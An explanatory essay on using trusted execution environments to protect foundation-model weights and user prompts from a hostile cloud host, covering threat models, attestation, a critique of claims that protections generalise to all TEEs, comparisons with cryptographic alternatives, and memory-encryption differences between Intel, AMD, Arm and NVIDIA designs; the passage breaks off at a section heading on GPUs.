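# Trusted execution environments as a defence for foundation models on a hostile host machine

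## What is a trusted execution environment, and what can an adversary who controls the host do?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a computer. The rest of the machine, including the operating system and everyone who administers it, should be unable to read or change the code and data inside. On an ordinary computer, by contrast, an administrator can read whatever is in memory, and most computer security depends on the administrator being honest. Chip makers and cloud companies sell TEEs as "confidential computing", and now also sell them as a way to protect foundation models. These are large models, mostly language models, that a developer trains on broad data and that others adapt to many tasks.

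Trusted execution environments are needed because ordinary encryption does not protect data while a processor is using it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose members include the main sellers of the technology, describes three states of data in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022): at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, and in use by a processor. Encryption protects data well in the first two states. For example, if a developer stores a model encrypted on a rented disk, a thief who copies the disk can't read the model.

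But running the model means turning the user's text into numbers and combining them with the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says this computation needs full access to inputs, outputs and weights. So while the model is serving users, its weights and the users' prompts are decrypted in memory. Cohere, another model developer, says in its *Security Model* that without confidential computing the company supplying the machines can read anything in host memory.

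Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it, but it is far too slow. *Fortify Your Foundations* (Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024), the paper from ETH Zurich and Intel Labs that made the case for running whole foundation models in TEEs, cites overheads of up to 10,000 times, with recognition of a handwritten digit taking minutes.

### Who can read what on an ordinary machine

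The host is the machine the model runs on, along with its firmware, system software and administrators. Firmware is the low-level code that starts the machine and configures its hardware. An operating system runs on top of the firmware. In a cloud, a hypervisor also runs there and divides one physical machine into several virtual machines so that customers can share it. Each customer's virtual machine, or guest, has its own operating system.

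The hypervisor allocates each guest's memory and can normally read it. The consortium says the protection should be in hardware because a breach in any layer of the stack can undo the security of the layers above it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a protective module inside the operating system would fail because another module could switch it off.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components that must behave correctly for a system to be secure. A bug in any of them can compromise the whole system. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, counts the hardware, the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the customer's own software in a normal cloud customer's TCB. A TEE is meant to remove the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor from the TCB. The processor, its manufacturer's firmware and whatever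 software the customer puts inside the TEE remain, so the TCB is smaller but still not small. ANSSI also warns that cloud companies often put some of their own code in the part that customers think of as theirs.

### How the protection works

There is no generally accepted definition of a TEE. The consortium's definition, which is as good as any, is an environment that gives some assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter the data in use, or alter the code. A bank that wants to run its own fine-tuned model on a rented server under those conditions would follow five steps.

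1. **Isolation.** The processor marks some memory as belonging to the TEE and checks every attempt to reach it, so that a read by the hypervisor fails or returns something useless. When the processor turns from the TEE to other work, it saves the contents of its registers (its tiny internal working memory) in the TEE's private memory and wipes them.
2. **Memory encryption.** Access checks only catch requests that pass through the processor, and main memory sits on separate chips. So the processor decrypts data as it comes in from memory, works on it, and encrypts it again on the way out. The keys stay in hardware, where no software can read them.
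3. **Measurement.** The untrusted host loads the bank's software into the TEE, since nothing else on the machine could. To expose tampering, the TEE's trusted components compute a cryptographic hash of what the host loaded, a fingerprint that changes if a single byte changes.
4. **Attestation.** The hardware signs a report containing that fingerprint and details of the processor and its firmware. The bank, somewhere else, checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the fingerprint is the one it expected.
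5. **Release of secrets.** Only now does the bank send the key that decrypts the model. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the signed report carries a fresh public key from the TEE. The bank's key server encrypts the model's key to it, and only the TEE can open the result.

The order of these steps matters because, as ANSSI points out, the program's code is readable before it starts, so the host could copy any secret stored in it. The program that first enters the TEE is therefore a generic loader that contains no secrets. The weights arrive encrypted, and the loader can decrypt them only after the check succeeds.

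These protections must also cover the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that prompts, weights and intermediate results all pass through GPU memory, so protecting only the main processor is not enough.

Intel's SGX, released in 2015, isolated a single application in what Intel called an enclave. Developers had to split their programs in two, memory-hungry workloads ran slowly, and SGX did not support GPUs. AMD's SEV followed in 2016 and encrypted the memory of a whole virtual machine. The security blog Unmitigated Risk calls it the first processor TEE designed with virtualisation in mind. SEV's successor, SEV-SNP (2021), and Intel's TDX (2023) made the confidential virtual machine (CVM) the usual form of TEE in the cloud, largely because existing software runs in one unchanged. NVIDIA brought a protected mode to GPUs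 with the H100 in 2022, and its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes newer systems that join up to eight GPUs over encrypted links. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI use such GPUs to protect proprietary weights on customers' own premises.

### A ladder of adversaries

Calling a TEE "secure against the host" means little unless we specify what an adversary who controls the host can do. *SoK* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of about thirty TEE designs from industry and academia, provides the most useful scale, which sorts attackers by the part of the machine they control.

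| Adversary | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another enclave | Its own code, inside a TEE on the same machine | A customer sharing the server |
| Ordinary application | Software without special privileges | A neighbouring virtual machine |
| System software | The operating system or hypervisor, and so memory and scheduling | An untrusted cloud hypervisor |
| Start-up | The code that configures memory and devices at boot | Tampered firmware |
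| Peripheral | An attached device that can issue its own reads and writes to memory | A device whose firmware an attacker has exploited remotely |
| Bus | Hardware on the connections between chips, and direct access to memory chips and disks | An interposer, a device that sits between processor and memory |
| Invasive | The chip itself, its clock and its voltage | Stripping a chip layer by layer |

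The system-software adversary has every power of the two above it in the table, but the powers don't always accumulate from one level to the next. Someone with a probe on the memory bus may not control the hypervisor, although in practice a person who can open the server can often both probe the bus and control the hypervisor.

The mechanisms from the previous section protect against different levels of attacker. Access checks in the processor work against software, but not against a device on the bus, which reads memory without going through the processor. Only encryption helps against such a device, but an attacker who cannot read a block of ciphertext can still record it and put it back later, so that the processor decrypts stale data. To prevent this, the processor must keep track of which version of each block is current, which takes extra storage and reduces speed.

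Schneider and colleagues note that no TEE design defends against an invasive attacker, and they exclude this attacker from the rest of their analysis. Invasive attacks include examining the chip under an electron microscope and disturbing its voltage or clock until it makes an error the attacker can exploit.

A side channel leaks information through observable behaviour, such as how long a computation takes or which memory pages it uses. Any of the adversaries in the table can try to exploit one, with varying success, and most commercial TEEs are not meant to stop such attacks.

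### The software adversary and the physical adversary

For a hosted model, two combinations of these powers matter most. The software host adversary controls all the host's software, from boot firmware to hypervisor, but does not touch the hardware. Examples are a rogue administrator working remotely and an outsider who has broken into the cloud company's management systems. The physical host adversary has the same control and can also open the machine and attach devices to it. This adversary reaches the bus rung immediately, and the invasive rung with enough equipment and patience.

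Whether a model owner faces an adversary with physical access or only software access depends mostly on whose building the server is in. A cloud company's employee may have passwords but no access to the racks, while a customer who runs the model on site has physical access to the server for as long as the contract lasts. On-site deployment is becoming common enough that there are products designed for it. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), customers are asking AI labs for increasingly valuable frontier models to run on infrastructure the customers control, where the lab has no technical means of enforcing the contract. NVIDIA publishes a reference design for the same situation. A physical adversary is therefore a realistic threat, at least to model weights.

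The sources disagree on whether TEEs are supposed to stop an adversary with physical access. The consortium counts anyone with such access as an outsider and places "basic" physical attacks in scope: chilling memory chips to preserve and read their contents, monitoring the bus, and plugging a hostile device into a port. It excludes only long or invasive work on the chip and tampering during manufacture. ANSSI, however, finds that the vendors' own documents explicitly place physical attacks out of scope. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks and side channels among the things its design does not protect against.

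The vendor's list matters most to a buyer because the vendor decides what to repair. Vendors leave out protection against physical attacks, but a RAND report on securing model weights, cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, requires it. The report strongly recommends confidential computing for models whose theft would be most dangerous, and says the TEE must include this protection.

News of a "broken" TEE can describe different events. Researchers may have found a flaw in the protection the vendor promised. They may have used an attack that the vendor had excluded from its protections from the start, such as a probe on the memory bus. Or the hardware may have worked as designed while the program inside it wrote every prompt to a log. NVIDIA says its design cannot prevent this kind of leak.

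### What a hostile host wants

The weights are the obvious target, since whoever copies them has the model. Chrapek and colleagues put the cost of training and fine-tuning alone at up to tens of millions of dollars. They are mainly concerned with banks, insurers and hospitals that adapt a public model to their own files. Such a model may have cost much less to make, but its weights can contain company secrets and customers' data. The thief also runs little risk, since copying is hard to detect at the scale of a cloud.

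Prompts and answers come next, along with any documents the system retrieves to help it answer. This material can include account statements at a bank or medical bills at an insurer, and it can be worth stealing even when the model itself is free to download. An attacker may also want the answers to train a rival model.

An attacker can also alter the model's behaviour without stealing anything. A saboteur can change weights at random until the answers get worse. The cloud company itself might quietly swap in a compressed version of the model to save money, or degrade an old model so that customers move to a new one. Chrapek and colleagues say that changes without users' consent happen in practice. Customers need assurance that the model answering is the one they paid for, which secrecy does not provide.

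How much a TEE must hide also depends on who trusts whom. Chrapek and colleagues assume that the model's provider trusts only the hardware, while the end user trusts the provider, as patients trust a hospital. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that any party might try to steal the others' secrets. This standard is harder to meet because a program written by the model's owner can keep prompts from the cloud company and still send them to the owner. Users who want to rule that out need a way to check the program.

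### What the host always keeps

A TEE stops the host from reading or altering protected memory. The host keeps control of almost everything else because it still has to run the machine. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* (Reshetova and Bilbao), the Linux kernel's own guide to the subject, lists the powers the host keeps. The host creates, pauses and destroys the guest, decides how much processor time, memory and network bandwidth the guest gets, and supplies the software images from which the guest starts.

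The host can always switch the model off. NVIDIA says the operator can cut the power, block the network or refuse to launch the virtual machine. Preventing this is outside the scope of the main threat models. It is a serious weakness for a hospital that relies on the model, but it hardly matters to a developer worried about theft, since switching the model off doesn't reveal its weights.

Control over inputs is more dangerous. Everything that enters or leaves the TEE passes through the host, which can read, change, delay or repeat anything the software inside has not encrypted and authenticated. The host can also report a false time to the guest, supply poor randomness to the generator on which the guest's encryption keys depend, or interrupt the guest at chosen moments. Operating system kernels are normally written to trust the hardware, but inside a CVM much of what looks like hardware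 is the adversary's software.

The host can also copy any ciphertext it handles, including the encrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could store the copies and decrypt them if the key leaks or the cipher is broken, even years later.

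## What is claimed about protecting foundation models in any trusted execution environment?

A host that can't read protected memory can still do a lot of harm. Chrapek and colleagues nevertheless argued in some detail in October 2024 that a TEE restricts the host enough to make a rented server safe for a foundation model. They also claimed, in a single sentence, that this holds for any TEE, which is a much broader claim with much less support.

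### Three parties and three threats

The argument involves a cloud provider, a model provider and users. The cloud provider rents out machines and rarely develops models itself. The model provider may be an AI company such as OpenAI, but Chrapek and colleagues mostly have banks and hospitals in mind, because they think these hold more confidential data than AI companies do. A bank's users are its customers, or its employees if the model does internal work.

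The bank trusts only the hardware, and its customers trust the bank.

Chrapek and colleagues group the attacks a hostile host might attempt into three types: eavesdropping, tampering and breach of contract. Eavesdroppers and tamperers act without the cloud provider's knowledge. An eavesdropper might also secretly query the model to extract private training data. In a breach of contract, the provider itself might store the weights at lower precision (quantisation) to save money, or train other models on the bank's data.

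As evidence that companies change models without asking, Chrapek and colleagues cite a study of how ChatGPT's behaviour changed over time. The study is a poor fit because it concerns a model provider, OpenAI, altering its own model, and in this threat model the users trust the model provider.

Better evidence comes from an audit of nine companies that were serving Meta's Llama models in mid-2024, described in *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on hosted models. Of 31 endpoints, 11 gave answers whose distribution differed from that of Meta's released weights. These companies were hosting someone else's model, which is the situation the bank worries about. The audit can't show motive, and some of the differences may come from careless configuration, but the customer gets a different model either way.

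### The nine steps

The remedy is a deployment procedure based on attestation. Suppose a bank has fine-tuned a public model on its clients' statements so that a client can ask how much she spent on groceries this month.

1. The bank asks the cloud provider for a TEE and names the software that should run in it.
2. The cloud provider starts the TEE and sends back a network address.
3. The bank asks the TEE for an attestation report. The report includes a public key, which the bank uses to encrypt everything it sends from then on.
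4. The bank passes the report to a verification service, which checks that it comes from a genuine TEE.
5. The bank compares the software and firmware fingerprints in the report with values it worked out before deployment.
6. The bank sends the decryption keys, and the TEE loads the encrypted model.
7. The bank opens the service to its clients.
8. The client connects directly to the TEE over an encrypted channel, using a certificate from the bank, and asks about her groceries.
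9. The client can check the attestation too. Her software can do this without bothering her if it uses RA-TLS, a protocol that carries the attestation inside the ordinary set-up of a secure connection.

Steps 1, 2 and 7 are ordinary cloud administration and protect nothing. The bank relies on three protections against eavesdropping: the encrypted channels in steps 3 and 8, the withholding of the keys until step 6, and the TEE's isolation while the model runs. No step stops an insider from querying the service, so the bank still has to check who its users are.

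A TEE's integrity protection guards against tampering. Some TEEs crash when someone alters their data, so a saboteur who wanted wrong answers causes an outage instead. This is better because banks notice outages, but it doesn't stop a saboteur who wants to cause one.

Steps 4 and 5 deal with the cloud provider that breaks its contract. Chrapek and colleagues say the bank compares the hash of the agreed model with a hash from the TEE, and that a match proves nobody has compressed or swapped the model. But the model arrives in step 6, after this check, so the start-up fingerprint can't cover the weights. The bank therefore has to make sure that the software it checked in step 5 rejects any weights that differ from the ones the bank encrypted, which is easy to do.

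Chrapek and colleagues point out two ways to lose these guarantees in practice. Many services put a gateway between users and servers, and if the encrypted connection ends at the gateway, the client can no longer check the TEE. Also, if the cloud provider runs the verification service in step 4, the bank has to trust the provider it wants protection from, unless that service runs in its own TEE and an outside party attests it.

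The flow suits a bank much better than a public chatbot. A chatbot's users may not trust the company that owns the model, so they need to check the program inside the TEE too. To allow this, Chrapek and colleagues suggest standard serving code with published hashes, but they admit that companies often regard their serving code as a competitive advantage and don't want to release it. Zhou and colleagues also object that a customer can neither switch on a TEE nor check its attestation unless the provider allows it. A bank can avoid this problem by renting a machine with a TEE, which most large clouds now offer, but someone who buys answers through another company's interface can't.

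### From one flow to every TEE

Chrapek and colleagues introduce their experiments with the sentence "Our flow and protections against a modern FM adversary generalize to all TEEs." (FM stands for foundation model.) They give no separate argument for it, but the rest of the paper suggests one:

1. Every TEE provides confidentiality, integrity and attestation.
2. The nine-step flow needs nothing else from the hardware.
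3. Used this way, those properties stop eavesdropping, tampering and breach of contract.
4. So the flow and its protections work in any TEE.

Premise 2 has the best support. None of the nine steps requires an Intel feature, and any product that can sign a report and keep a key secret could carry them out. Chrapek and colleagues also argue for premise 3, threat by threat, and they seem mostly right except about outages.

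They simply assume premise 1. They describe in general terms what TEEs do and list products from Intel, AMD, ARM and NVIDIA, but they don't check that each product fits the description. The premise is also ambiguous. If "TEE" means anything that provides confidentiality, integrity and attestation, the premise is true by definition, but a buyer can't use the conclusion to judge any particular chip. If it means whatever vendors sell under that name, someone has to check each product to establish the premise.

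Premise 1 also depends on whom the TEE is meant to keep out. A bank that trusts only the hardware seems to want protection from everyone at the cloud provider, including a technician with a key to the server room. Chrapek and colleagues don't discuss attackers who open the machine, or side channels. The premise is at least plausible against a software host adversary, but much harder to defend against a physical one, since vendors generally don't promise that protection.

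The paper itself contains something close to a counterexample. Chrapek and colleagues acknowledge that GPU TEEs currently have a different threat model from those in ordinary processors. NVIDIA's H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, and its links to the processor and to other GPUs lack the automatic encryption that Intel uses between its processors, so software has to encrypt the data and copy it through a staging area. They say the flow still applies to GPUs "in principle", which is fair because an H100 can attest. But their claim also covers the protections, which are weaker on a chip that doesn't encrypt its memory.

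The experiments don't fill this gap. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters in two Intel products, SGX and TDX, on one Intel server. They chose Intel partly because it let them compare a process TEE with a CVM on the same machine. They measured only speed, finding overheads of roughly 10% or less, and did not try to steal the weights. They also did not test AMD's TEE, which the large clouds also offer.

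Four of the six authors worked at Intel Labs, and Intel supplied the hardware and some of the support for the research. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and anyone with a similar server can repeat them using the public configuration files. But the researchers tested only Intel's products and are making a claim about every vendor's.

### What the paper leaves out

Chrapek and colleagues (2024) exclude models that run on several machines at once. They say that spreading the work enlarges the TCB considerably and that answering prompts doesn't usually require it. Excluding this case was reasonable for a model with 13 billion parameters, but it looks less reasonable for the strongest open models of 2026. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, cite an estimate that running one of these, Kimi K3, takes a cluster of high-end GPUs costing between $0.55 million and $1 million.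 A bank that wants a model of that size may have to run it on several machines, which is the case that Chrapek and colleagues exclude.

Training is also outside the threat model, although the paper outlines how TEEs might help with it. A TEE could check a dataset for personal information or copyright violations, then sign a statement that links the hash of the data to the hash of the finished model. A buyer could then verify what went into the model without seeing the data.

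The paper also treats extraction as a lesser concern, arguing that it scales badly to large models. In an extraction attack, an outsider tries to copy a model by sending it many queries. A TEE would not stop this anyway, because the attacker only uses the service as intended.

### The case against the alternatives

Chrapek and colleagues compare TEEs with homomorphic encryption, multiparty computation, and watermarks and related machine-learning methods. The table also includes two other methods relevant to the same threats.

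| Method | How it works | Hides weights from the host? | Hides prompts from the host? | Shows which model ran? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark or signature | The owner builds a recognisable pattern into the weights or the answers | No | No | Partly |
| Statistical test | The customer compares the service's answers with those of a trusted copy | No | No | Often, with enough samples |
| Homomorphic encryption | The host computes on encrypted numbers that it can't decrypt | Not in the Llama systems described below | Yes | Not by itself |
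| Multiparty computation | Several parties compute on shares of the data that mean nothing separately | Yes, if the parties don't collude | Yes, if the parties don't collude | Not by itself |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The host proves that it did the agreed computation, without showing the weights to whoever checks | No | No | Yes |
| TEE | The hardware isolates the computation | Yes | Yes | Yes, through attestation |

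The main complaint about watermarks is that they help only after a theft, when the owner wants to prove where a model came from. They also often require retraining, can make the model less accurate, can interfere with one another, and don't keep prompts private. These are good reasons not to rely on watermarks for secrecy. A TEE leaves the model unchanged, so the owner can still add a watermark.

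Chrapek and colleagues accept that a signature in the model partly covers tampering and breach of contract. Outside testing can now do more than they suggest. Zhou and colleagues describe a test that needs about ten answers per prompt on average and had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations. The customer can run it without the host's help but needs a trusted copy of the weights for comparison, which the bank in the example has because it made the model.

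*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that such tests struggle to detect quantisation, and that a dishonest host can weaken them a lot by using the cheaper model for only some of the answers, chosen at random. A newer method, in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), works better against this trick. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found no software method that works reliably against a determined provider, and lists TEE attestation among the possible remedies. A bank should probably still run the tests, since they are cheap, but treat a pass as weak evidence.

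Homomorphic encryption has become much faster since the paper dismissed it. The figure of minutes to recognise one handwritten digit came from an early system. By September 2026, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, could process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, with an 8-billion-parameter model in 366 seconds on one H100. In November, You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, cut the time for a prompt of the same length to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times cover only the prompt, and each word of the answer takes more computation, so the method is still too slow for everyday questions.

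Besides being slow, the system that Fan and colleagues built would expose the bank's model to the server. The server holds the weights unencrypted, and Fan and colleagues state plainly that they don't protect them. This makes sense if the model's owner runs the server and only the user has something to hide, but the bank also wants to hide its model from the server. A faster version of the same system would protect the client's prompt, but the cloud provider could still read the weights.

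Multiparty computation can hide both, but it is slow too. According to Zhou and colleagues, the first system to run a 7-billion-parameter model this way took about five minutes per output token with three parties. The parties also have to keep their shares to themselves, and a bank that doesn't trust any single cloud company may struggle to find several that it trusts not to collude.

Chrapek and colleagues also object that neither cryptographic method protects integrity. This is true of many current systems, but not of the methods in general. Fan and colleagues assume a server that is curious but follows the rules, and *FuseFSS* (2026), a two-server system for language models, makes a similar assumption, which excludes a host that quietly swaps the model. However, Merbaum and colleagues list several systems that add proofs of correctness to homomorphic encryption, and Pal, Zahran and colleagues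 (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, argue that a method for keeping prompts private can be adapted to verify the answers with little computation.

The 2024 comparison leaves out zero-knowledge proofs, a serious rival to attestation because they don't require trust in a chip maker. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation moves the customer's trust to the vendor's root keys, its firmware and its resistance to side channels. The usual drawback of proofs is the computation they require. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives proving times of 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token for published systems, with a slowdown of between 10 and 1,000 times for the two systems where one is reported. Proofs take longer for large models. Merbaum and colleagues report that FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, needs 58.8 seconds on an H100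 to prove one token from a 400-billion-parameter Llama model after a 1,024-token prompt.

Checks that require less computation provide less certainty. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits the host to a record of its computation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 388 seconds. However, the protocol relies on an assumption about how far apart the internal values of different models are. Song's system checks a random sample of the work, and at its default setting a provider could skip just under half the computation and still pass.

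None of this helps against eavesdropping, because the cloud provider produces the proof and has to see the weights and the prompts to do so. A proof could therefore replace attestation for the bank, but not isolation.

Merbaum and colleagues instead have the client's own computer do the small non-linear steps and send the big matrix multiplications to an untrusted server. The client can check the results much faster than it could recompute them. A laptop could use the 400-billion-parameter Llama model this way at 7 to 15 tokens per second. The system can also disguise the prompt, but this takes a round trip for every multiplication and is practical only over a very fast link. The weights have to be public, so the method can't be used with a secret model. Merbaum and colleagues suggest that it could supplement TEEs inside data centres, where a GPU in a TEE could send the big matrix multiplications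 to unprotected GPUs.

The comparison supports the paper's case on secrecy. Of the options compared, only a TEE would let a bank hide both its weights and its clients' prompts from the host and still answer at normal speed. The case on integrity is weaker than Chrapek and colleagues make it, because customers can now get some assurance without special hardware, in some cases with very little overhead.

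### The claim in 2025

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues returned to the subject in September 2025 with *Confidential LLM Inference*. All four authors work at ETH Zurich, but Intel again provided support and hardware, and they thank the four Intel researchers from 2024 for their feedback.

The sentence about all TEEs and the nine-step flow are gone. Instead, the paper states that its "insights can be generalized to other TEE deployments" and to other language-model systems. The change from "all" to "other" matters less than the change of subject. The insights are twelve findings, nearly all about speed, cost and ease of use, and the paper gives reasons to expect them to carry over. For example, Intel's two products represent the two common designs, and AMD's TEE uses mechanisms similar to TDX and shows similar overheads in benchmarks. These are decent reasons to expect similar speed, but they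 would be much weaker reasons to expect similar security, since two designs can run equally fast while only one has a security flaw.

The 2025 paper calls TEEs "the only viable method" for protecting language models in use, a stronger claim than the 2024 paper's description of them as practical and effective. It also acknowledges that TEEs lack the formal guarantees of homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation. These two statements are consistent if "viable" means fast enough to use.

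The new paper also compares the security of different TEEs, this time with tests on an H100 GPU. It describes processor TEEs as more mature than the H100, with a stricter security model. It cites the H100's unencrypted memory and the unprotected links between GPUs, both of which the 2024 paper had mentioned in passing. Of the two Intel products, SGX requires trust in less software than TDX, which brings a whole operating system inside the boundary. For small models with the strictest security needs, the new paper recommends a processor TEE over an H100.

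This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 sentence. If some TEEs are stricter than others, a protection that holds on an Intel processor may not hold on a GPU, and someone has to check each one. The ranking may also change. The authors say that NVIDIA's B100 encrypts both its memory and its links, but they couldn't test it because no cloud provider yet offered it in confidential mode.

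## How do the types of trusted execution environment differ in what they protect?

Schneider and colleagues' survey found that most TEE designs aim for some subset of four protections: a launch that outsiders can verify, isolation while the program runs, secure access to devices, and storage that only the right program can unlock. Only about a third of the designs discuss this kind of storage. The claim that one deployment flow works in all TEEs relies on a stronger assumption, that every TEE provides confidentiality, integrity and attestation.

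The table compares the products that Chrapek and colleagues listed as TEEs in 2024, plus NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs. SGX has two rows because Intel changed its memory protection when it moved SGX from laptops to servers. A replay attack replaces current data with an older version.

| Type | Unit isolated | Trusted besides the chip | Memory encryption | Integrity and replay protection | Links between chips | Root of attestation |
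|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX, client | One application or part of one | The enclave's own code | Yes, different on every write | Both, even against a device on the memory bus | One processor only | Intel |
| SGX, server | One application or part of one | The enclave's own code | Yes, deterministic | Access control; no replay protection on the bus | Encrypted between processors | Intel |
| TDX | Virtual machine | Guest operating system, Intel's TDX module | Yes, deterministic | Access control, optional checksum; no replay protection on the bus | Encrypted between processors | Intel |
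| SEV-SNP | Virtual machine | Guest operating system, AMD's firmware | Yes, deterministic | Access control only | Reportedly encrypted between processors | AMD |
| TrustZone | A "secure world" that trusted applications share | Secure operating system, device maker's firmware | Not required | Access control only | Left to the chip maker | None in the architecture |
| CCA | Virtual machine ("realm") | Guest operating system, Arm's realm manager and monitor | Yes, details left to the chip maker | Access control; more is optional | Left to the chip maker | Chip maker |
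| Hopper (H100) | Whole GPU, attached to a CVM | Everything in the CVM, NVIDIA's firmware | None for the GPU's own memory | Both on PCIe; access control in GPU memory | PCIe encrypted, NVLink not | NVIDIA, plus the CPU's vendor |
| Blackwell (B200) | One to eight GPUs, attached to a CVM | Everything in the CVM, NVIDIA's firmware | Not documented for the GPU's own memory | Both on PCIe; access control in GPU memory | PCIe and NVLink encrypted | NVIDIA, plus the CPU's vendor |

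PCIe is the standard connection between a processor and devices such as GPUs. NVLink is NVIDIA's faster connection from one GPU to another.

### What has to be trusted

SGX's main advantage is that it leaves the operating system outside the enclave. Programs still need something to open files and manage memory, so Chrapek and colleagues ran theirs on Gramine, a thin software layer inside the enclave that intercepts these requests and encrypts files before they leave the enclave. They also ran PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, inside the enclave. A language model's enclave therefore contains a lot of code, though less than a CVM does.

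With TDX or SEV-SNP, the guest operating system is inside the boundary. The customer has to set up disk encryption separately, according to Chrapek and colleagues, and also has to trust the vendor's management code. Intel supplies a signed program, the TDX module, that sits between the hypervisor and the protected guests. AMD gives a similar job to firmware on a small separate processor inside the chip.

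TrustZone is hard to compare with the other types, and Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that some people don't count it as a TEE. It divides a processor into a normal world and a secure world. In its usual form, on phones, the device's maker decides what runs in the secure world, and all the trusted applications there depend on one small operating system. This suits a phone company protecting payment keys, but it doesn't give a bank a private environment on a rented server.

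CCA, Arm's later design, is much closer to TDX. It isolates virtual machines, with a small program called the realm management monitor between them and the hypervisor. Arm publishes the architecture but other companies build the chips, so two CCA products can differ in how they encrypt memory and whether they detect tampering with it. Chrapek and colleagues left Arm out of their 2025 tests because cloud providers did not widely offer it.

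### Deterministic memory encryption

Most of the processors in the table encrypt memory with AES, the standard cipher, in a mode called XTS or a close relative of it. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes. XTS adds a second ingredient, the tweak, which depends on where in memory the block is stored:

*C* = E(K₁, *P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*, where *T* = E(K₂, *i*) ⊗ αʲ

*P* is the original block and *C* is the encrypted one. E is AES, and K₁ and K₂ are secret keys. The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. *i* comes from the physical address of a stretch of memory, and *j* is the block's position within that stretch. Multiplying by αʲ, in a special arithmetic on 128-bit numbers, gives each block its own tweak *T*.

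Nothing in this formula changes over time, so writing the same value to the same address twice under the same keys produces the same ciphertext both times. Cryptographers call this kind of encryption deterministic.

To see the effect in a toy version with 4-bit blocks, suppose the tweak is 0011 at address A and 0101 at address B, and the cipher turns 1001 into 0110, 1000 into 0001, and 1111 into 1000.

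| Write | Address | Value | Value ⊕ tweak | After the cipher | Stored ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1010 | 1001 | 0110 | 0101 |
| 2 | A | 1011 | 1000 | 0001 | 0010 |
| 3 | A | 1010 | 1001 | 0110 | 0101 |
| 4 | B | 1010 | 1111 | 1000 | 1101 |

Someone who watches address A sees the ciphertext change from 0101 to 0010 and back to 0101, so they know without any key that the value changed and then changed back. The fourth write stores the same value at address B, where the tweak produces a different ciphertext. The observer therefore can't find repeated text across memory by looking for repeated ciphertext.

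The leak matters most for data that a program keeps rewriting. A model's weights are mostly written to memory once and stay there, so watching that memory reveals little. Cryptographic software that processes a secret key is much more exposed, because it may repeatedly write one of two values to the same place depending on a bit of the key. Researchers have built working attacks that exploit this.

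The types also differ in who can see the ciphertext of protected memory. TDX stops host software from reading it, so an observer needs hardware on the memory bus. AMD let the hypervisor read ciphertext for several generations before adding an option to hide it.

### Two products called SGX

The first SGX processors didn't have this weakness. They kept a version counter for each 64-byte line of protected memory and increased it on every write. The counter went into the encryption, so writing the same value twice produced two different ciphertexts. Each line also had an authentication code, a short checksum that nobody can compute without the key.

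An attacker on the memory bus could still try to restore an old line along with its old code and counter. To catch this, Intel arranged the counters in a tree, where each level authenticates the one below, and kept the root inside the processor. Old data then fails the check because it no longer matches the root. Freshness is the property that the processor always gets the most recent version of what it wrote.

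Ensuring freshness limited the size of the enclave. The early chips reserved 128 MB for protected memory, but programs could use only about 94 MB because counters and authentication codes took up most of the rest. Checking the integrity tree also required extra memory accesses.

When Intel brought SGX to its mainstream servers in 2021, it raised the limit on enclave memory to as much as 512 GB per processor by dropping the integrity tree and switching to deterministic encryption. The server version still stops the operating system from reading or writing enclave memory, but it can't detect whether a device on the memory bus has replaced a line of memory with an older copy.

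SGX's guarantees depend on the processor, so a buyer who knows only that a product uses SGX doesn't know which guarantees it offers. Chrapek and colleagues wrote in 2024 that memory encryption and "integrity checks" protect all the data in an enclave. They ran their experiments on a server processor, where those checks don't catch replayed data, but they don't mention this limitation.

The CVM designs also use access control to protect a guest's memory from the hypervisor. Under SEV-SNP, the processor keeps a table of which guest owns each page of memory and blocks the hypervisor from writing to a guest's pages. AMD's earlier SEV had no such table, so a hypervisor could corrupt or replay a guest's encrypted memory in software. TDX has similar access control and can also attach a 28-bit authentication code to each cache line. The code catches random changes to the ciphertext, but it has no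 version counter, so an attacker can restore an old line with its old code without failing the check.

All these designs protect integrity fairly well against an adversary who controls the host's software. Of the processor designs in the table, only client SGX was built to detect a replay attack by an adversary with physical access to the machine.

### How a GPU joins the protected area

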